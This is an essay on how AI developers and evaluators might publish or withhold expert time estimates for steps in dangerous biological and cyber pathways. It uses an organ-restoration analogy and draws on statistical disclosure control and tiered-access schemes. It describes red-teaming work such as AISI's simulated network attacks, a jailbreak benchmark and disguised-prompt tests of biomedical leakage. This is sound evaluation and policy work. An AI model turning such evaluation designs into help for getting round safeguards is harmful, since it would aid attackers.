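Forecasts for the trial by Hong and colleagues also bear on how much to trust an expert's estimate of a step. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to predict that 18.8% of participants without AI and 40.4% of those with it would complete the core tasks. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The survey forecasts were about twice the actual rate for the group without AI and about five times the actual rate for the group with it. The size of the error is uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. Some tasks proved much harder than the experts and the pilot tests had suggested, while another proved easier.

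Estimates for real weapons steps mostly depend on the same kind of judgement. If specialists can be this wrong about harmless tasks in a well-equipped laboratory, a confidential table of durations may contain similar errors that nobody has found. Publishing forecasts and results for benign proxies is a relatively safe way to learn how far to trust the people who fill in such tables, and a developer could do it regularly without revealing an estimate for any dangerous step.

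The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is already out of date as a measure of AI. The researchers caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

### Why cyber evaluators publish more

Cybersecurity evaluators publish figures that biology evaluators withhold or never collect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

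AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

That post also tracks time horizons on a separate set of shorter tasks. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task, and it has timed experts on more than a third of them. The longest takes 12 hours. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two strongest models it tested after that were well ahead of both trends.

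AISI itself publishes much of the evidence that readers could use to dispute these figures. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use them to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. AISI also restricts how much text a model may process on each task, because otherwise models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. As a check, it compares its trend with METR's results for software, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This comparison is possible only because both organisations publish their methods and results.

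Even so, the posts give only the total time for the simulated attack, 20 hours, and no figure for each of the 32 steps. A reader learns how many steps each model completed, but can't tell whether one step accounts for most of that time.

One reason for the greater openness about cyber results is that many people can use the information to protect their systems. AISI follows its results with advice to install security updates, control who has access to systems and keep thorough logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes similar guidance for businesses. There is no comparable advice for the general public about a step in a biological weapons pathway.

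The simulations are also artificial. The model starts with access to the network, faces no human defenders and incurs no penalty for setting off an alarm. The 20-hour figure therefore applies to an exercise that AISI invented, and a criminal with a real target can't learn from it which part of the job will take longest.

Evaluators in biology also have fewer measurements to publish because the law bars them from timing anyone on most steps toward a biological weapon, whereas an institute can time experts as they attack its own network.

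The times people took to complete hacking tasks were often public before AI evaluators needed them, because hackers compete for sport. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses such times to grade its cybersecurity tests, but sorts its biology and chemistry tests by sensitivity. The cybersecurity tests are 40 challenges from past competitions, each labelled easy, medium or hard according to how quickly people had solved it. Some of the biology and chemistry tests are public, some are private because they test abilities with both good and bad uses, and some are private because they correspond directly to work on harmful agents or on deliberate proxies for those agents.

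Meta's results also give some reason for caution about using human solving times to judge difficulty for AI. Code World Model solved half of the easy challenges, 11% of the medium ones and 12.5% of the hard ones. Another model in the comparison solved none of the medium challenges but 12.5% of the hard ones. There were only eight hard challenges, so 12.5% was a single success, which makes these results less surprising, but Meta agrees that the labels don't always match how difficult the challenges are for models.

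Each of these reasons for openness may weaken as models improve. AISI plans to build simulations with active defenders and real-time monitoring, because undefended networks no longer challenge the best models. A criminal would learn more from a step-by-step breakdown of a successful attack on a well-defended network than from the current totals. Security updates help only if defenders install them before attackers exploit the flaws, and stronger models may leave defenders less time to do so.

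Developers still publish warnings at the highest level of risk. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before the announcement, and gave transparency with the public and security specialists as its reason. The announcement shows that a developer can warn defenders quickly without giving anyone a timed list of steps. The case for openness in cybersecurity is strongest for warnings and totals of this kind.

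Cybersecurity evaluators also sometimes keep material secret for reasons unrelated to attackers. The security company Irregular describes its methods in *CyScenarioBench* but keeps the test questions private to avoid contamination, in which questions leak into a model's training data and the model can recall the answers. People can exploit leaks too, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one of their question sets because a few participants had found the questions online.

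A developer may withhold a test to keep its questions out of models' training data, so readers can't assume that a withheld test is dangerous. If this contamination is the developer's only concern, it can still publish how long people took to answer the questions without publishing the questions themselves.

### Verdicts in system cards

In the system cards they publish with their most capable models, developers state their main conclusions about weapons as capability levels. Anthropic judges in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the next level, CB-2, which would mean replacing the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

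Anthropic's wording of the two levels there doesn't include a number of hours, unlike its 2025 checkpoint for software. But the judgement about CB-2 is partly about time. According to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's assessment focuses on whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. To say how much a model accelerates someone, an evaluator has to know or assume how long the work takes without it.

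A developer could publish the size of the speed-up without naming the step or giving its duration. If it said that its model cuts the work on one step by a quarter, readers could argue about whether that is meaningful without knowing that the step is the voicing or that it takes 200 hours, and an attacker would learn very little.

The tests behind such a verdict can also be older than the model. The reviewers believed that Anthropic introduced its newest automated CB-2 test in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026. Reusing an older test makes it easier to compare successive models, but the test may become too easy within months if models improve as quickly in biology as they have in software.

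Some model cards give readers an indirect route to human times. Liu and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI named tasks from ABC-Bench in model cards published in 2025. A reader who finds a score there can look up the benchmark paper and learn that the human experts had five hours, what their qualifications were and how badly most of them did. When a developer uses a private test, the reader has only the card's information about the people in the comparison.

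OpenAI (2026) also leads with a level in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. The company lists later changes to the card by date. On 22 September, for example, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. Any published duration estimate would need a similar record, because the time measured for human experts can change when an evaluator recruits better ones or corrects a task. Any threshold that depended on the old figure would then need to be checked again.

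A level shows whether a model is above or below a threshold, but not how far it is from it. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the 200 hours that voicing takes, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. Models with 50-hour and 190-hour horizons are both below the threshold. At that rate, models would reach it in eight months starting from 50 hours, and in nine days starting from 190.

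## Can the figures be blurred or redacted and still be useful?

A capability level gives outsiders very little to check, while a full table of durations shows attackers the bottleneck. An evaluator could publish something in between. For the town church's organ, whose five steps take 2, 4, 8, 40 and 200 hours, the options might look like this:

| Method | What the evaluator publishes |
| --- | --- |
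| Tenfold bands | Survey, keyboard and pipe: 1–10 hours. Bellows: 10–100. Voicing: 100–1,000 |
| Total alone | Five steps, 254 hours |
| No step names | 2, 4, 8, 40 and 200 hours |
| Count of steps | A model with a 40-hour horizon has at least even odds on four of the five steps |
| Random noise | Survey 3 hours, keyboard 2, pipe 13, bellows 27, voicing 310 |
| Benign proxy | Voicing a small practice set takes 25 hours |
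| Delay | Nothing now, and the full table in a year |

A good method of blurring or redacting the figures would keep the volunteers from learning which step will stop them, but still let a critic judge whether a developer's 100-hour threshold is set at the right level.

### Bands

Tenfold bands make the three short steps indistinguishable, but the voicing still stands out, alone in the top band.

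Information theory can measure how much of the ranking the bands reveal. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Five steps can come in 120 different orders, so a full ranking carries log2(120), or about 6.9 bits, for a reader who starts with no idea of the order. The bands hide only the order of the three short steps, which has six possibilities and accounts for 2.6 bits, so they reveal the other 4.3. That includes all of the log2(5), or 2.3 bits, needed to identify the longest step.

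Wider bands don't fix this. With hundredfold bands (1 to 100 hours and 100 to 10,000), the bellows joins the short steps and the bands reveal only 2.3 bits, but those bits identify the voicing as the longest step. Rounding hides the exact durations but still reveals the bottleneck, at least when one step is much longer than the others. That is also when an attacker has the most to gain from knowing the bottleneck.

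Moving the band edges works better. With edges at 3, 30 and 300 hours, the bellows and the voicing share a band, so the volunteers are left with two candidates. Yet these bands reveal more about the ranking as a whole, 4.9 bits, because they separate the survey from the keyboard. An evaluator should therefore ask which facts a set of bands reveals, since the number of bits is a poor guide to the harm.

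The critic learns less from the shifted bands. With the original bands, they know that the voicing takes at least 100 hours, so a model at the 100-hour threshold has between a 12% and a 50% chance of completing it. With the shifted bands, the chance could be from 28% to 74%, and the critic can't tell whether the voicing, which is the longest step, takes more or less than 100 hours. To allow that check, the evaluator has to put a band edge at or near the threshold, and here that edge separates the bellows from the voicing.

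Blurred figures still allow rough forecasts. If models have a 40-hour horizon that doubles every four months, the original bands put the voicing within reach in 5 to 19 months, compared with nine months using the exact figure.

Some substantive criticism is possible with duration bands alone. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's public task data to show that large claims about AI progress rested on only 14 samples. It also pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model completed no tasks lasting two to four hours. Both criticisms require only the number of tasks in each band and the success rate there.

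### Totals and blanked-out rows

The total, 254 hours, doesn't name the bottleneck, but it is also too vague for a critic to judge the threshold.

A total can still reveal the approximate size of its largest part. Statistical offices face this problem in business surveys, where one company may account for most of a published figure. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook on protecting official statistics, gives the hypothetical example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. Anyone who knows that the region has one very big company can closely estimate that company's turnover from the regional total.

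To catch such cases, statisticians use the p% rule. They subtract the two largest contributions from the total, and if what remains is less than p% of the largest, they treat the total as unsafe, because the second-largest company can subtract its own figure and get a close upper estimate of its rival's. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) gives 10%, 15% and 20% as typical values of p. For the organ, subtracting 200 hours for the voicing and 40 for the bellows from the total of 254 leaves 14 hours, or 7% of the voicing, so the total fails at all three values. A leather worker who knows that the bellows take 40 hours can conclude that the voicing takes at most 214.

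But the rule assumes that the reader can already identify the largest contributor. The volunteers can't, and the total doesn't help them. The total is therefore fairly safe to share with readers who don't know the bottleneck, but it gives those who do a more precise figure.

Blanking out one row works much less well if the total stays in the table, because anyone can subtract the four visible steps, which add up to 54 hours, from the total of 254 and recover the missing 200. Statisticians prevent this with secondary suppression, which means hiding another figure to protect the first, but the protection depends on which figure they choose. If the evaluator hides the survey along with the voicing, the two blanks add up to 202 hours, and anyone who knows that surveys are quick can tell that the voicing takes nearly all of that time. If the evaluator hides the bellows instead, the blanks add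 up to 240 hours, and a reader can tell that one of the two steps takes at least 120 hours, but not which.

### Durations without names

If the evaluator publishes the five durations in order of length but leaves out the step names, the critic can still make every check that depends only on the numbers, such as judging the 100-hour threshold and forecasting when the longest step will come within reach. But specialists can no longer correct the figures, because a leather worker, for example, can't tell which duration belongs to the bellows.

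An attacker may be able to restore the names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent pseudonymous profiles and conversations and full internet access. The agent identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, work that would take a human investigator hours. The comparison is loose because a profile holds many more clues than a single duration. But an attacker here has only five names to match, and a competent organ builder would match them at a glance.

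The volunteers are not competent organ builders. If they wrongly believe the bellows are the main obstacle, they will write "200" next to the bellows and feel more certain than before. Leaving out the names therefore protects best against the readers whom the full table would help most, and the critic loses less by it than by any other method here. However, the evaluator has to avoid listing the durations in the order of the work, because everyone knows that a restoration starts with a survey and could match it to the first figure, 2 hours.

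### Subtracting one report from the next

An evaluator could leave out durations and publish only how many steps a model can complete, much as AISI does for its simulated cyberattacks. A critic who reads "four of five" knows that one step is left, but not whether it takes 41 hours or 4,000.

The counts become more informative over several reports. Suppose the evaluator counts a step as within reach when it takes no longer than the model's horizon, and METR publishes the horizons. A reader who sees three steps for a model with a 16-hour horizon and four for a model with a 40-hour horizon knows that the additional step takes between 16 and 40 hours. Each new model with a horizon between those two narrows the range.

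Counts and hours together are worse. Suppose three successive reports give these figures:

| Report | Hours of work the model completed | Steps completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 14 of 254 | 3 of 5 |
| Second | 54 of 254 | 4 of 5 |
| Third | 254 of 254 | 5 of 5 |

The second model completed one more step than the first and 40 more hours of work, so that step takes 40 hours. The third completed one more step than the second and 200 more hours of work, so that step takes 200 hours. A reader can therefore calculate the exact durations of the two longest steps, although no report contains them. If the models are public, the volunteers can also find the names of these steps by trying each model on each step. The 200-hour step is the one that the second model fails and the third completes.

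Percentages would still reveal the relative lengths of the steps. If the reports had used 6%, 21% and 100%, the increases would be 15 and 79 points, and the last step would look about five times as long as the one before.

Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing. *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the same handbook, gives an invented example with two tables of hours worked by people in one area. One table counts people who work under 20 hours, and the other counts those who work under 25. Each looks harmless on its own, but subtracting one count from the other shows that exactly one man works between 20 and 24 hours. The Government Analysis Function recommends that statisticians always use the same categories. That wouldn't help with the organ, because the categories are "completed" and "not completed", and steps move from one to the other as models improve.

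A minimum group size would help. *Magnitude tabular data* says that agencies normally want at least three contributors behind a published figure. If an evaluator applied the same rule to the change between two reports, nobody could isolate a single step. But for the organ, this would allow only the first report, because an update would need to cover at least three steps and only two remain. The rule is more practical for a pathway with 30 steps.

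Averages across AI systems have the same weakness. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests how well systems withstand attempts to get around their safeguards. It publishes results for each category of harm only as an average over the eight systems tested (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Suppose the average for one category were 20%, and rose to 24% when the consortium added a ninth system and left the other eight results unchanged. A reader could then calculate the ninth system's rate as 9 × 24 − 8 × 20, or 56%. If the consortium replaced several systems at once, readers couldn't work out any single system's rate this way.

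Maple and colleagues treat every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. Differencing, in which someone works out a withheld figure by comparing published ones, is a strong reason to do so. An evaluator has to check each new figure against everything already in print, including figures from other organisations, and a figure that is safe today may limit what anyone can safely publish next year.

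### Random noise

Statistical offices also protect figures by changing them at random. The noisy version of the organ table multiplies each duration by a random factor between a half and two. This can change the order of the survey and the keyboard, but it can't hide that voicing is the bottleneck, because voicing always comes out between 100 and 400 hours and the bellows between 20 and 80.

Noise large enough to hide the bottleneck makes the figures nearly useless to the critic. If the typical error is a factor of four in either direction (a standard deviation of two doublings), an attacker who compared the bellows with the voicing would still correctly pick the voicing as the longer step about four times in five. With the same error, the critic's forecast would typically be wrong by two doublings, or eight months, when the true wait is about nine months.

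Repeated reports weaken even this protection if the evaluator draws new noise for each one, because a reader can average them. Averaging four reports reduces the typical error from a factor of four to a factor of two, and averaging sixteen reduces it to a factor of about 1.4. The cell key method, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics developed for its 2006 census, addresses this by giving the same figure the same noise wherever it appears.

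*Frequency tables* also warns that publishing the largest possible change is especially risky, because an attacker can use it to narrow down the true value. But a critic needs to know the size of the noise to tell whether a published 310 hours means that the voicing takes longer than the 100-hour threshold.

Duration estimates contain plenty of error even before anyone adds noise to them. METR publishes a single figure for the human time on each task, so when *Think Fast* (2026) reused some of those figures to study models that answer without writing out their reasoning, it had to supply its own range, from 0.7 to 1.5 times each figure. An evaluator who published the real uncertainty in an estimate, say 100 to 400 hours, would blur the figure as much as added noise does and would also give critics accurate information.

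### Benign proxies

An evaluator could instead publish full details of a harmless proxy task, such as voicing a practice set of organ pipes one-eighth the size of the real set, which takes a builder 25 hours. Outsiders could time another builder, run new models on the task and dispute the marking. This allows more independent checking than any of the other methods.

To apply the result to the threshold, though, a critic has to know that the practice set stands for the longest step and that the real job is eight times as big. If the evaluator publishes both facts, anyone can work out the 200 hours. Otherwise, the critic learns only whether a model can voice a small set of pipes. To keep the figure secret, the evaluator would have to conceal the match between tasks and steps that Liu and colleagues recommend.

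A proxy may also be a poor guide to the real task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how similar tasks are along several dimensions, then testing whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Their example of a passing mark is a proxy that explains more than 25% of the variation in new data, which is a low bar because nearly three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

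They also want researchers to publish the similarity values, so that others can place new proxies on the same scale. This is a good idea for most research, but in a weapons pathway, a value linking a harmless task to a dangerous step helps readers identify that step. An evaluator could publish the values for pairs of harmless tasks and withhold the rest. Outsiders could then check whether the scale predicts anything, but they would have to trust the evaluator's value for the last link, from proxy to weapon.

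Another possible compromise is to publish only a sample, as METR does with about 15% of its tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that 50% time horizons were generally similar when the public tasks were excluded, although Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. A public sample can show outsiders how the tests work, but an evaluator still has to report whether the private tasks produce similar results.

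Some evaluators withhold even their proxies. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, uses safe proxies in all its hazard tests. For one comparison of five AI models, the researchers used 100 proxies for toxins and 100 harmless controls. They calculated error rates and confidence intervals for each model, but left the sequences out of the release. Readers can see how often each model was wrong, but can't test another model on the same set.

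### Publishing later

Delaying publication keeps the figures from attackers for a while, but it also gives the evaluator time to change them. If the developer's model turns out to be more capable than expected, the evaluator could quietly raise the estimate for the voicing from 200 hours to 400.

Software security has a way to rule this out. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software and lists them in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company first publishes only a date and a hash for each flaw. The hash is a string of characters calculated from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the document, and even a tiny change to the document would produce a different hash. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the severity.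 When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw and publishes the document, so anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches.

An evaluator could do the same with a duration table, but would have to add a long random string to the table before calculating the hash, and publish the string along with the table. The string is needed because a table of five numbers is much easier to guess than a description of a software flaw. If each step has 100 plausible durations, there are ten billion possible tables, and an ordinary computer could calculate the hash of every one within hours.

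Delay is harder to justify for a pathway than for software. Software maintainers can fix a flaw before the details come out, although Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported. An organ has no equivalent fix, and its voicing will still take an expert 200 hours next year. If models' time horizons double every four months, a 40-hour horizon will grow to 320 hours during a one-year delay. The critic would learn that the longest step takes 200 hours only after models had passed that length. Delayed release is useful for checking whether an evaluator was honest, but it comes too late to correct a threshold.

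### Placeholders

The remaining option is to remove the sensitive details and publish the rest. Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) do this in *BioDisclose*, which tests how much risky biomedical detail AI systems reveal when someone disguises a request as, for example, historical research. They wrote 24 scenarios, phrased each in 20 ways, and gave the resulting 480 prompts to five systems. They graded each answer on four levels, from a refusal to a complete procedure.

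The public descriptions replace restricted materials and technical values with abstract placeholders. The release policy makes public these descriptions, redacted prompt templates, the grading rubric, the scoring and statistics code, and the aggregate results, but not the unredacted high-risk prompts. The researchers handle each answer according to its grade. They can generally share refusals and general discussion after a routine check, may redact answers with some technical detail, and withhold complete procedures. They can release the grades separately from the text of the answers.

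Critics can still make many checks with that separation. One system's provider blocked 93 of the 480 requests. Zhu and colleagues counted these as refusals, so the 103 answers that contained technical detail were 21.5% of the total. A critic who prefers to exclude the blocked requests can divide 103 by the remaining 387 and get 26.6%, which the paper also reports. Critics can also check the margins of error. The 20 versions of each scenario are closely related, so the researchers calculated uncertainty from 24 scenarios instead of 480 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 3.1% to 16.7% for a system with a rate of 9.2%.

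The automatic grader can be checked in the same way. Two people independently graded 250 of the answers and then settled their differences. They agreed with the grader on 85% of the answers it marked as containing technical detail, and the grader also marked 91% of the answers they had marked.

Redaction prevents other checks. Critics can't tell whether a withheld answer deserved its grade, or whether the detail behind a placeholder is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. They also can't test a new model on the original prompts.

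For the organ, the same treatment would replace both the names and the hours. The evaluator would publish the standard for passing each step and the number of steps each model passed. A critic could argue that the standard was too lenient or that a model had too few attempts, but couldn't tell whether a 100-hour threshold is below the longest step, because the hours would no longer be given.

Readers can make many criticisms of a test without seeing the hour estimates. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests cover details such as how many questions a test has, who the human experts were, how they performed, and what score would show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The summary checklist has no item for step durations. It does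 have one for a sample question, but developers may redact major parts of a sensitive question if readers can still see how complex the task is. A developer could meet most of this standard without publishing a duration table in any form.

Even with placeholders, aggregate results can be harmful. Zhu and colleagues report how often each system revealed technical detail in each of six fields, and how well each kind of disguise worked on it. Maple and colleagues withhold the equivalent breakdowns for the systems they tested. They plan to publish the breakdowns for most categories once they have margins of error, but for weapons of mass harm they expect to only ever publish averages across all the systems. Someone deciding which AI system to ask for help, and how to phrase the request, could learn more from a detailed table of results than from a redacted prompt.

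## Who is given the full figures, and on what terms?

An evaluator could publish a blurred or redacted duration table and give the full one to people who can show they need it and agree to conditions. Scientists already share some sensitive biological data this way, and AI developers have proposed something similar for their safety tests.

### The developers' three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) grew out of expert discussions and reflects early thinking among the Forum's member companies. It sorts the information from a biological safety test into three tiers:

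| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone | Research question, field, general methods, participants' background, models tested, sample tasks, how the results were analysed, main findings, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, outside facilitators | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques for improving a model's performance |
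| Private | The model's developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

The Forum wants evaluators to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. Nobody could meet that burden for step durations today, because there is so little evidence of what attackers do with them.

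The Forum's list doesn't include duration estimates, but its other recommendations suggest how it would treat them. It wants evaluators to publish human baselines (how well people did on the same test) because readers need them to interpret a model's score and they probably don't add to the risk. If a builder takes 25 hours to voice a small practice set of organ pipes, that time is a baseline for a harmless task and belongs in the public tier. A table for the real organ that lists the hours for each named step is much closer to a "fully specified threat model", which the Forum would share only with trusted contacts and keep "mostly private" for the gravest threats.

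The Forum also puts the detailed interpretation of proxy tests in the second tier, so an evaluator could publish the 25 hours but would tell only trusted contacts that the practice set stands in for the voicing and is an eighth of its size.

A duration becomes sensitive only when a reader can tell which step of a pathway it belongs to. In a footnote, for example, the Forum suggests that a developer might publish how many hours its staff spent trying to get the best performance out of a model, while keeping most details of their techniques in the second tier.

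These are recommendations, and evaluators have already published more than the Forum advises. It recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private, but Hong and colleagues published much of that detail from their laboratory trial, with approval from a board that included a Forum representative. The Forum called its tiers preliminary and said it aimed to refine them, but its website still carried the March 2025 text in August 2026.

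### Openness that depends on the result

The Forum marks eight of the 18 items in its tiers as ones that might change tier depending on a test's results. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. It also says that researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk if a model has crossed a capability threshold.

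There are good reasons for both. If a model can't voice an organ pipe, a detailed account of its failure won't help the volunteers much. Outsiders need that account because the developer is using the failure to justify releasing the model without extra safeguards. A developer that announces its model has crossed a threshold is admitting something inconvenient, so critics have less reason to doubt it.

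When developers withhold details about a model, readers can infer that it may be dangerous. Suppose one model in five crosses a threshold, and developers publish detailed reports on 90% of the models that don't cross it and 10% of those that do. Out of 100 models, 26 get no detailed report, and 18 of those crossed the threshold. A reader who finds the detail missing can therefore put the chance that the model crossed at 69%, up from 20%. If developers withheld details for half of the models that didn't cross, perhaps for commercial reasons, the chance would be only 31%. Developers can avoid revealing dangerous results this way only if they often withhold details about harmless ones too, which deprives critics of the details they most need.

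This hardly matters for the overall verdict, since the developer publishes the risk level anyway, but it matters more for individual steps. Suppose an evaluator reports in detail on each step that a model fails and leaves out the steps it can complete. The report on a model with a 16-hour horizon covers the bellows and the voicing, and the report on the next model, with a 40-hour horizon, covers only the voicing. The volunteers can see that the second model can now complete the bellows step, and if that model is public, they can ask it for help.

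An evaluator can avoid sending this signal by choosing a report format before testing and keeping to it whatever the results. But that format has to be safe for even the worst result, so reports on harmless models would contain less than some of the Forum's experts want.

Another reason a results-dependent rule fits durations badly is that, unlike scores, they don't depend on the model. An expert needs 200 hours for the voicing whichever model the evaluator is testing. A developer might publish the full table to support its claim that a model with a 40-hour horizon probably can't do the voicing. Models may reach 200 hours about nine months later, and the developer can then keep the new model's results private but can't take back the durations. Anyone deciding whether to publish a table should therefore assume that models will soon cross the threshold.

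### Two flu papers and no middle tier

Tiered access needs someone to run the middle tier, and in 2011 nobody was doing that. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

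The board didn't want to keep those details from everyone, because flu researchers and health officials could use them, for example to recognise worrying changes in viruses collected from sick birds. Alberts, by then the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the US government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

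No such plan ever took effect. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and what would happen if a recipient passed the details on. There were also legal obstacles. US export controls largely exempt published research, but a scientist who sent unpublished details to a foreign laboratory might need a licence, and a government agency that held the full papers might have to release them under freedom-of-information law. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could build a system of restricted sharing quickly enough. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

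At the end of March the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, backing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. New information from the researchers had made the immediate danger look smaller, and the difficulty of sharing the details selectively also counted in favour of publication. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June.

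The board recommended redaction before anyone had a system for delivering the missing parts to those who needed them. Once it was clear that nobody could build one in time, the only choices left were to publish everything or to withhold the details from people who could use them. An evaluator with a duration table has an easier task. Far fewer people need the table, none of them needs it to detect the next outbreak, and the evaluator can settle the terms of access before any expert fills in a row.

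### A gatekeeper with an endowment

Microsoft's researchers had a middle tier of access ready when they published their paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The paper tested whether the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders could recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Some of the data could help someone trying to evade those checks, so the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, handles requests for it.

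According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants then sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms, and receive the data.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author of the paper, explained the three restricted tiers in a Microsoft Research podcast. The first contains the test items, the second adds whether the software caught each one, and the third contains the code. The authors assigned the tiers according to how much each kind of material would help someone who wanted to do harm, beyond what that person could already do with public tools. An evaluator could divide a duration table in a similar way, with step names in the first tier, hours in the second, and the assumptions and failure rates behind those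 hours in the third.

Alexanian said that most people with a reason to see the data should be able to get it, so IBBIS looks mainly for reasons to refuse an applicant. An applicant without a recognised institution can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job. Microsoft paid for an endowment to fund the storage and administration permanently. Microsoft believes the scheme is the first use of tiered access to manage an information hazard that a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed.

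The same careful sorting seems to have let the public see more. The team released a preliminary version of its paper in December 2024, and Alexanian said a lot of information went back in before the final version. Scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found even the preliminary version much more convincing than other warnings they had read about AI and biosecurity, which contained little data.

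But the process was slow. Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist on the project, said that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. At four months per doubling, models' time horizons would grow more than twentyfold in a year and a half, so a duration table would lose most of its usefulness before a debate that long ended. Wittmann hopes that the project has made such work easier for others, and an evaluator could copy the procedure without repeating the whole debate.

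When the scheme opened, Alexanian called it a pilot and hoped a number of people would get through. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have announced how many have applied or succeeded. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the scheme works. If IBBIS had given no one the data, that could mean nobody had asked or the committee had refused everyone. A yearly count of requests, approvals and refusals would settle this, and it's hard to see how an attacker could use it.

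The arrangement is a weaker precedent for durations than it first appears, because the flaw Microsoft's team found had a partial fix and a duration has no equivalent. The DNA manufacturers updated their software before the team disclosed the flaw, so a leak now would do less harm than one in 2023 would have.

IBBIS is also not fully independent of the research it controls access to. Alexanian helped write the paper, and Microsoft paid for the access programme. But a permanent endowment gives a funder less influence than a grant it can decline to renew, and an evaluator setting up a similar programme would do well to use one.

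### How to check who is asking

Microsoft's account doesn't explain what separates a legitimate request from a suspicious one. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, are more specific. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, after interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It covers AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, and doesn't deal with test results or durations. Access depends both on the risk a tool poses and on whether users receive the whole tool or only send queries to one that someone else runs:

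| Risk level | Who may have the whole tool | Who may query a hosted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

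The holder might check an email address and an affiliation to confirm that someone is an identifiable, legitimate user. When the user also needs a reason for access, the holder might check government-issued ID or arrange a video call, and look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or call a colleague who knows about the work. Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from DNA manufacturers, whose checks on the most sensitive orders are even stricter.

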